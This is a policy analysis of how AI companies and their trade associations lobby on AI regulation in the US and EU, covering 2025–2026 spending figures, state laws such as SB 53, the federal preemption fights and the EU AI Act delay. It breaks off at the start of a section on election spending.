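Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. That is 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. A lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 6,110. Companies and their associations accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest.

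Individual companies' filings give more precise spending figures, but they cover every subject a company lobbied on, including child safety and privacy in Meta's case. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), except for OpenAI's upper limit. That limit follows from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which reports that OpenAI set its own spending record of $1 million in early 2026.

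| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Below $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the fast growth in lobbying spending is at the newer companies. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about what they had in earlier years, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. According to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September, the most of any big technology company. That is almost exactly what it spent a year before.

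Even these numbers vary by source. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter, probably because Issue One counts more of Alphabet's businesses. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table total only $4.4 million. POGO must be counting something that the other sources leave out, so its growth rate is more useful than its total.

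European figures are harder to compare because organisations declare their own annual lobbying costs in the EU's transparency register and don't separate AI from other subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Meetings are a better measure of access on AI specifically. Industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, whose figure Wei and colleagues cite. This share is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many groups of each kind asked for a meeting.

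### What interviews and news reports can show

These figures don't measure what the money achieved. To study that, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had watched the lobbying, including congressional staff, academics and think tank experts, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

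| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees thought companies set the agenda by persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, or by publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for discussing what a law should require. Donations came up as important in only four interviews. They may matter more now, because the industry's big campaign groups came after the interviews (see *Can election spending change AI policy?*).

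Most of the interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or would never be adopted. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the form of regulatory capture that people in the industry often warn about. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The researchers interviewed only 17 people and did not choose them at random. They also excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, which avoided self-serving answers but left out the people who know best what the companies asked for and how often officials refused. Like other surveys of reputation, the interviews show what informed people believe about influence. If 15 of 17 believe that companies set the agenda, the claim is probably worth investigating, but they could all have read the same articles.

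News coverage has a similar weakness. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, followed by companies breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

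The researchers collected 25 of the 100 articles because they dealt with regulation and capture, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, though both covered the same industry in roughly the same years. This suggests that the count depends mostly on which articles are included, and that reporters covering a summit seldom see the lobbying.

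Assigning the labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before comparing notes they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", are things that companies do whether or not a policy is at stake. Under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, these would be at most attempts at capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't measure how much capture occurs or link any mechanism to an outcome, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* repeats the caution about causes. The list is a useful guide to what an investigator might look for, but it is much weaker support for the paper's claim that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies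 as an emergency.

### Why the richer side often loses

The best-known research on lobbying outcomes attributes less influence to companies. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that most campaigns failed, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. The two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Leech, who worked on the original study, and Pfaff restate the finding in a later paper, saying that in most cases the groups with the most money were not the most likely to win.

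Lobbying can affect policy even when studies find no benefit from it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of stopping a bill if nobody lobbies. Its own campaign would raise that to 70%, and its opponents' campaign would lower it to 30%. If both sides lobby with equal skill, the chance stays at 50%. A researcher who compared many such contests would see no benefit from lobbying, although either side's chance of winning would fall by 20 percentage points if it alone stopped. The Sunlight Foundation makes a similar argument to reconcile the 98-issue study with Gilens's finding that business groups are influential. The resources on each side may cancel out, while a few well-established groups still do better than the rest.

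Companies also spend more when they are in trouble. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model. Both companies reported record spending on lobbying for that quarter. Because their spending peaked when they fared worst, comparing it with their results shows very little about whether the lobbyists helped.

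The strong advantage of existing policy matters even more for AI. Studies of attempts to change policy start from existing policy, which may already reflect earlier victories by well-resourced groups. The United States has no general law on frontier models, so a company that wants none already has the policy it prefers. If no law passes, it will be hard to tell whether the company's lobbying or the ordinary difficulty of passing a law was responsible.

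So Wei's interviewees can be right that AI companies set the agenda even if the 98-issue study is right that money rarely decides who wins. The interviewees described influence over which ideas officials consider, whereas the study began with issues on which groups were already lobbying. The argument that opposing lobbyists cancel each other out applies less well to AI where nearly all the companies agree, because advocacy groups have far fewer lobbyists. *What do business associations win when companies act together?* covers those cases.

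### Three companies and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan allows a rough test of what lobbying gains, because the companies published their requests in March 2025 and the White House published the plan in July. The table covers the main requests of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the last column lists others who wanted the same thing.

| Request | Who asked | In the plan? | Who else wanted it |
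|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds | Amazon, Microsoft; the administration already opposed heavy regulation |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | All three | Yes | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft; the president had declared an energy emergency in January |
| More use of AI in government | All three | Yes | The administration |
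| Federal capacity to evaluate advanced models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Amazon |
| Looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Google | No | Nvidia |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Partly: stronger enforcement | The president had ordered a search for loopholes in January |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | No mention | Meta |
| Better data on AI's effects on jobs | Anthropic | Yes | Some economists |

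By a simple count, Anthropic did best. The plan included four of Anthropic's five requests and part of the fifth. OpenAI got three of six and part of another. Google got two of five and part of another, though it spent far more on lobbying than Anthropic that year.

Most of these successes are weak evidence of influence. The administration already wanted faster permits, more AI in government and fewer loopholes in export controls. It also opposed heavy regulation, regardless of who asked. Several companies wanted the government to be able to evaluate models, so that success can't be attributed to any one of them. The remaining success, Anthropic's request for better data on jobs, was inexpensive and uncontroversial to grant. Federal statisticians were already asking businesses about AI, so the government may have improved the data even without the request.

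But removing every shared request probably goes too far. If six companies asked for faster permits and together persuaded officials to go further than they had planned, all six had some influence, but the method counts none of it. The administration may also have formed its earlier views with the industry's help, since Andreessen was already advising Trump. The comparison shows very little in the plan that any one of the three companies clearly won by itself.

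In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh looks at more companies and reaches a more confident conclusion. He argues that the similarities can't be coincidence because the Administrative Procedure Act obliges agencies to consider comments. But that duty did not apply, because the plan was not a binding rule. His better evidence is that Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan promised to explore one. Officials are less likely to have thought of such a narrow measure by themselves, though another company or an association could also have suggested it.

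Dinesh also treats chip exports as a defeat for Google and OpenAI, because the plan called for stricter enforcement. But the companies had already got much of what they wanted in May, when the Trump administration dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule, which both had objected to. Comparing requests with a single document leaves out decisions like this one, which came two months before the plan and in a different form.

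### Who got into the room in Brussels

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a clearer case of unequal access. All participants could join the large online meetings and comment in writing on the drafts, but the companies that develop the models could also attend separate workshops with the independent experts writing the code. In an April 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that other participants had little chance to speak, and that in the large meetings they could mostly just submit written questions and upvote one another's.

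In 2024, before the workshops began, the Commission said it would share minutes with the other participants. It explained that developers would have their own workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a reasonable argument for asking developers whether a testing requirement is workable, but a poor one for giving them more say over which risks the code should cover, because the people exposed to those risks have at least as much at stake.

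The drafts moved in a direction many developers wanted. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The final version of July 2025 requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It gives them more discretion over threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

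The workshops may have contributed to this, but developers could make the same arguments in writing. The US government also wrote to the Commission that spring to oppose the code. The drafters included researchers with long-standing concerns about catastrophic risks, who might have chosen a short list without any pressure. A researcher would need the workshop minutes and each draft with its changes to tell these explanations apart.

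Some companies that had access were still dissatisfied with the code. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security. These objections suggest that the developers did not write the code to suit themselves.

### Chip exports, where companies want opposite things

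AI companies lobby for different policies, and they disagree most openly about selling chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, loses a large market when the government restricts exports. It argues that China will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips, and it argues that selling them endangers national security. Each company's view of the national interest matches its commercial interest, though that doesn't make either view wrong.

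The dispute became unusually public in April 2025, when Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

That autumn Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they buy enormous numbers of chips for their data centres. Anthropic also supported it, while Nvidia opposed it. According to figures in Axios, Amazon and Microsoft together spent $6.4 million on all their lobbying between July and September, and Nvidia spent $1.9 million. Yet congressional leaders left the measure out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A few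 days later Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which was more powerful than the chips the government had permitted before.

The GAIN AI Act's failure fits the 98-issue study, because the side with less money won by defending existing law. The H200 decision changed policy, so it is better evidence that Nvidia had leverage. Huang had met Trump that month and had argued for chip sales to China all year. But Trump had his own reasons, including a trade truce with China and a 25% share of the revenue for the US government.

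Nvidia's advantage did not last. By December 2026 the annual defence bill contained three chip export bills, including the temporary ban on Blackwell sales to China, although Huang still sat on the president's advisory council. He could persuade a president to make an exception, but he also needed Congress not to pass restrictions of its own.

Copyright divides a different set of companies. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid more to outside lobbyists in 2025 than Apple or Anthropic did. Mitch Glazier, head of the recording industry's association, says the administration's position on copyright changed a great deal between May and December of that year. His members pay for the lobbying, so he has a reason to say it worked. Still, the Action Plan left out the training exception that OpenAI and Google had asked for, even though the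 president said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they use.

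## What do business associations win when companies act together?

Technology companies often lobby through associations when they want the same thing. Since early 2025 their associations have been asking Congress for preemption, a national law that would displace state laws on AI. The campaign is a good test of the industry's leverage because most large companies and the president supported it. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. European companies had more success with a more modest request, a delay to parts of the AI Act.

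### Why companies lobby through associations

Companies save money by acting together because one legal team can read bills for all of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Associations tend to specialise in this legal work, which may be why they cite law much more than companies do when they comment on federal AI policy.

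An association can also argue publicly for an unpopular position so that its members don't have to. The 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But much of the public argument for it came from associations, whose names few voters would recognise.

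Companies sometimes sign alongside their own associations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft and several associations that Meta belongs to. A long list of supporters may therefore represent fewer separate interests than it seems to.

In return for these benefits, companies have to settle for positions that the other members will accept. TechNet, an association of technology executives, said in June 2026 that a draft federal AI law "should help advance the long-overdue conversation". In July, when the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, it welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". It did not endorse either version. Its members may have disagreed, or it may have wanted to stay on good terms with the sponsors while they were still changing the text.

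Companies that want to take a sharper position can form a temporary coalition. In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked the administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign the request, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why firms with a common interest may still fail to organise. A lenient law benefits every firm in an industry, including those that contributed nothing to the campaign for it, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay.

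Suppose such a law is worth $200 million to an industry, and a $6 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign is then worth $20 million to the industry. A company that would get 40% of the benefit expects to gain $8 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign alone if it had to. In an industry of a hundred equal firms, each expects to gain only $200,000. They would all benefit if each paid $60,000. But a firm that refuses to pay saves $60,000 and, if the campaign becomes 1% less effective without it, loses only about $2,000.

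Olson concluded that an industry with a few large firms organises more easily than one with many small firms, and that the large firms tend to pay more than their share. A group of many small firms has to offer something that only members receive, such as legal briefings or introductions to officials. On this theory, AI developers should organise very easily, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and each has a lot at stake.

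### Developers, users and small firms

Most businesses affected by AI laws use systems that others built, and their associations also supported the 2025 campaign. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the National Retail Federation and the National Association of Manufacturers alongside the Consumer Technology Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents both developers and users.

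AI developers and the businesses that use their systems had reason to worry about different laws. A developer of frontier models cares most about rules on testing models and disclosing how it trained them. A retailer that screens job applicants with software cares more about rules on discrimination, such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which imposed duties on both developers and the businesses that used their systems. Developers and users can also oppose each other, because each would prefer the other to be liable when a system causes harm. A ban on all state AI laws would have pleased both groups, but a ban that covers only the development of models helps the retailer much less.

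Joining an association gives a small firm staff who follow legislation and access to meetings it would struggle to get alone. Larger members benefit too, because small firms' difficulties attract more sympathy than their own. In 2025 the US Chamber argued that conflicting state rules would hit small businesses hardest, and the American Innovators Network, a start-up group that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch, called them "a complete barrier to entry". A moratorium on state rules would also have benefited large companies.

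Sharing an association with large firms works badly for small firms when their complaint is about the large ones. In July 2026 more than 200 start-ups and investors launched the Little Tech Association, which supports antitrust bills against dominant platforms. CCIA and NetChoice, both associations of large internet companies, had opposed an earlier version of one of those bills. Lau and colleagues report that the new association also wrote to the administration to oppose a possible ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many start-ups rely on because they are cheap. A small firm probably gets most from an association of similar firms, although by Olson's reasoning such associations are the hardest to keep funded.

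### The state laws at issue

Industry's concern about state law grew with SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several associations opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

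SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much milder. It makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Two technology associations, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, still lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it.

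The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53, because it would have forbidden companies to release models that were too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

Companies therefore had considerable influence in the states, where they had helped to stop one bill and probably to weaken another. But they had to win repeatedly, in many legislatures, and a loss in California could affect them everywhere because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. The conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity complained in a letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), that a few states could in effect set national standards this way. CCIA, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology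 Association also signed the letter.

The federal government was also friendlier to AI developers than California and New York were. Democrats ran both states, while in 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House opposed heavy regulation. Congress often fails to agree on new laws. If it suspended state AI laws and then didn't pass a replacement, developers would face no AI-specific rules.

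### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so the ban's supporters didn't need Democratic votes. But under Senate rules each part of such a bill must directly concern the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband.

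Tying the moratorium on state AI laws to broadband funding satisfied the Senate's adviser on procedure but gave senators another reason to oppose it. Cruz's committee said the money at stake was a new, optional $500 million programme. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put all $42 billion of an existing broadband programme at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans worried about those grants and some thought their own states had good AI laws.

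The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, was concerned about its effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission (Accounting Today, *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*). She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. She then withdrew from the deal, citing problems with the wording, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

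That vote makes the associations' defeat look worse than it was. Cruz voted to remove the provision because by then it was certain to fail. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the two sides had plainly been much closer a day earlier. The associations came close to winning a shorter moratorium with exemptions, and they seem to have lost it because Blackburn changed her mind.

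### The defence bill and the executive order

The associations' allies tried again that autumn. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he was looking at adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). On 18 November Trump called in a post for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in IAPP, *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*). The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025).

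Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed votes from both parties. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, voted to oppose any language blocking state AI laws. Other opponents included child-safety groups, Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports.

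Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the industry and its allies for first seeking a ban on state rules without offering serious federal rules to replace them. Blackburn's later proposal fits that explanation. She had led the revolt against the moratorium, but in March 2026 she proposed her own "one federal rulebook for AI". Her draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers and protected children who use chatbots, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She seems to have objected more to the moratorium's lack of federal rules than to preemption itself.

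Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, a condition similar to one that had caused trouble in the Senate.

The president can't cancel a state law by order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at every stage. The government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, which may be difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although nearly all of that pork came from elsewhere. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would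 override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. NetChoice filed comments supporting the administration's aims, and EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The associations still wanted legislation after the order. Seven weeks later, the Americans for Prosperity letter asked Congress for temporary preemption while lawmakers worked on a national framework.

Industry's clearest gain in this period came in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement. It removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to EPIC in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Polis had signed the original law with reservations in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it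 once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was likely anyway.

Other states continued to pass AI laws. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. In July, Illinois enacted a frontier model safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic seeks state laws that raise the standard for the most capable systems, while OpenAI wants states to agree on a common baseline.

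### The Great American AI Act

The associations' best chance of a law came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them.

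In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards, but state legislatures would have lost the power to set stricter ones.

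Unlike earlier attempts, the House draft bill paired preemption with federal rules, which created a new disagreement between industry and the bill's sponsors. NetChoice called the draft "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it thought could expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

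Opponents thought the sponsors had conceded too much in exchange for those requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. More than 100 unions, child-safety groups and other organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Even Bullock (2026), who in *Congress Should Do Something* considered the bill the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

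On 23 July the sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would let the new AI security office write rules after public notice and comment. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

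On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline that would turn its preemption clause into a floor. States could then keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. The proposals in Congress had shrunk a long way in eighteen months:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | The Senate removed a revised version, 99 to 1 |
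| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | AI-specific laws with some exemptions, for five years | Blackburn withdrew |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws in those areas that are weaker than the federal one | Full text not released by late November |

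By December 2026 the associations had an executive order that no court had tested, and a leading House bill was changing in ways they opposed. They will have to start again in January with a Democratic House. Super PACs that favoured preemption had also spent heavily on the elections.

Companies usually benefit when Congress does nothing, but here inaction left the state laws in place. Industry therefore had to overcome the advantage that *Lobbying and Policy Change* found existing policy has on most issues. Industry's opponents were also better organised than Olson's theory might suggest. Most people have too little at stake in AI law to pay for a campaign, but unions and child-safety groups already had members who had joined for other reasons. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators were defending their own powers, and Republican senators could not easily dismiss Republican governors.

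### One rulebook or fifty?

The case for a single national rule is quite strong in principle, because AI models are used across state lines and complying with several sets of rules costs money without necessarily making anyone safer. Even Transformer, which welcomed the industry's defeat, says almost everyone agrees that federal regulation would be better than state regulation. Opponents of the Great American AI Act also accept a national approach, provided states can add to it.

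Industry's numbers are less convincing. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. If state laws hardly slow adoption, most of the saving disappears. The count of state bills is also a poor measure of conflict between laws, because most bills never pass and many that do pass cover narrow subjects such as election deepfakes.

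The argument about start-ups has some force against state rules on everyday uses of AI, since a small company selling hiring software in twenty states might have to comply with twenty different laws. It is weak against SB 53, because that law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Yet the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on developing models and left those on using them in place, so it would have given many small businesses very little relief.

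Demand Progress replies that there is no real patchwork, because states have deliberately kept their few regulatory laws consistent. New York's amendments support this, since they brought its law close to California's. But the laws may not stay consistent. Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and if more states try to outdo one another, their laws will diverge.

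Opponents have a stronger argument against the distinction between developing a model and using it. Demand Progress argues that a company can only stop a model from helping to build a bioweapon by training it differently, so almost any rule about a model's behaviour could count as a rule about development. This is overstated, because companies also filter outputs and restrict who can use a model. But training matters enough that a company could argue in court that such a rule regulates development. Demand Progress fears that state attorneys general with small budgets would drop cases rather than spend years on that question.

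Temporary preemption would weaken the incentive to write good federal rules, although its supporters say it would give Congress time to write them. Companies subject to SB 53 have a reason to help pass a reasonable federal law, but they could wait if preemption left them with no rules to follow. The argument for a single rulebook therefore supports a federal law with real duties in it, but gives little support to a moratorium.

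A floor avoids this problem but gives companies much less uniformity, since they would still have to watch fifty legislatures for stricter laws. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. If a state requires fewer audits than the federal law but faster incident reports, it isn't obvious which protects people more.

### The campaign to delay the EU's AI Act

European companies already had a single rulebook in the AI Act, but many wanted more time before it applied. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The delay would cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which were due to apply that August, and those on high-risk uses, most of which were due a year later. CCIA's European office had called for a pause the week before.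 Consumer and civil rights groups urged the Commission to reject any delay.

A Commission spokesman immediately ruled out a pause or grace period, and the developers' duties began on schedule. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify digital law. More than 120 civil society groups and unions condemned the package as a historic rollback of digital rights.

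Parliament and the Council adopted the delay in 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The companies had asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second. They got no delay to the duties on general-purpose models. Legislators also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which the companies had not requested.

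The letter probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. The standards bodies writing the detailed technical requirements were well behind schedule, so many companies could not have known in August 2026 how to comply. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause before the letter appeared. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for one in September. The late standards gave the Commission a practical reason for a delay that companies and some governments already wanted. The companies may have influenced the length of the delay more than the decision to delay.

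The European campaign had several advantages over the American one. It asked legislators to postpone rules that had not yet taken effect, which is easier to accept than cancelling laws already in force. Most Commission proposals eventually become law, whereas the American associations needed the approval of both chambers of Congress and could be defeated in several ways. American preemption would also have taken power from state officials, who fought it, while delaying the AI Act took none from national governments, some of which wanted more time to prepare their own authorities.

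In Europe, companies that use AI or build it into products, including banks, manufacturers and employers, gained the most. Developers of the most capable models gained much less. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and in the United States SB 53 has applied to them since January.

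## Can election spending change AI policy?

Some people who wanted Congress to override state AI laws also tried to change who sits in Congress, and others set up a rival network to elect supporters of stricter rules. AI groups spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, but the money probably decided few of them. It could still affect policy if legislators avoid the subject for fear of becoming the next target, though this effect is much harder to observe.

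### The strategy that worked for cryptocurrency

In 2026 an individual could give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 per election, and companies could not give to candidates from their own funds. These limits don't apply to super PACs, which are campaign groups that can buy as many advertisements for or against a candidate as they like, provided they don't coordinate them with a campaign.

In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies may spend as much as they like on independent political advertising. Two months later an appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow* that groups that only fund such advertising, now known as super PACs, may accept donations of any size. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but these can include nonprofit advocacy groups, which usually don't have to disclose theirs.

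The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent close to $200 million in 2024, according to the LPE Project. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the industry built up an enormous fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the regulations it wanted, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* lists about $10 million spent against Katie Porter, who lost her California primary, and similar sums spent in support of Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won. In July 2025 Trump signed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

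By then Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's main funders, was preparing to try the same thing with AI.

### Leading the Future and Public First

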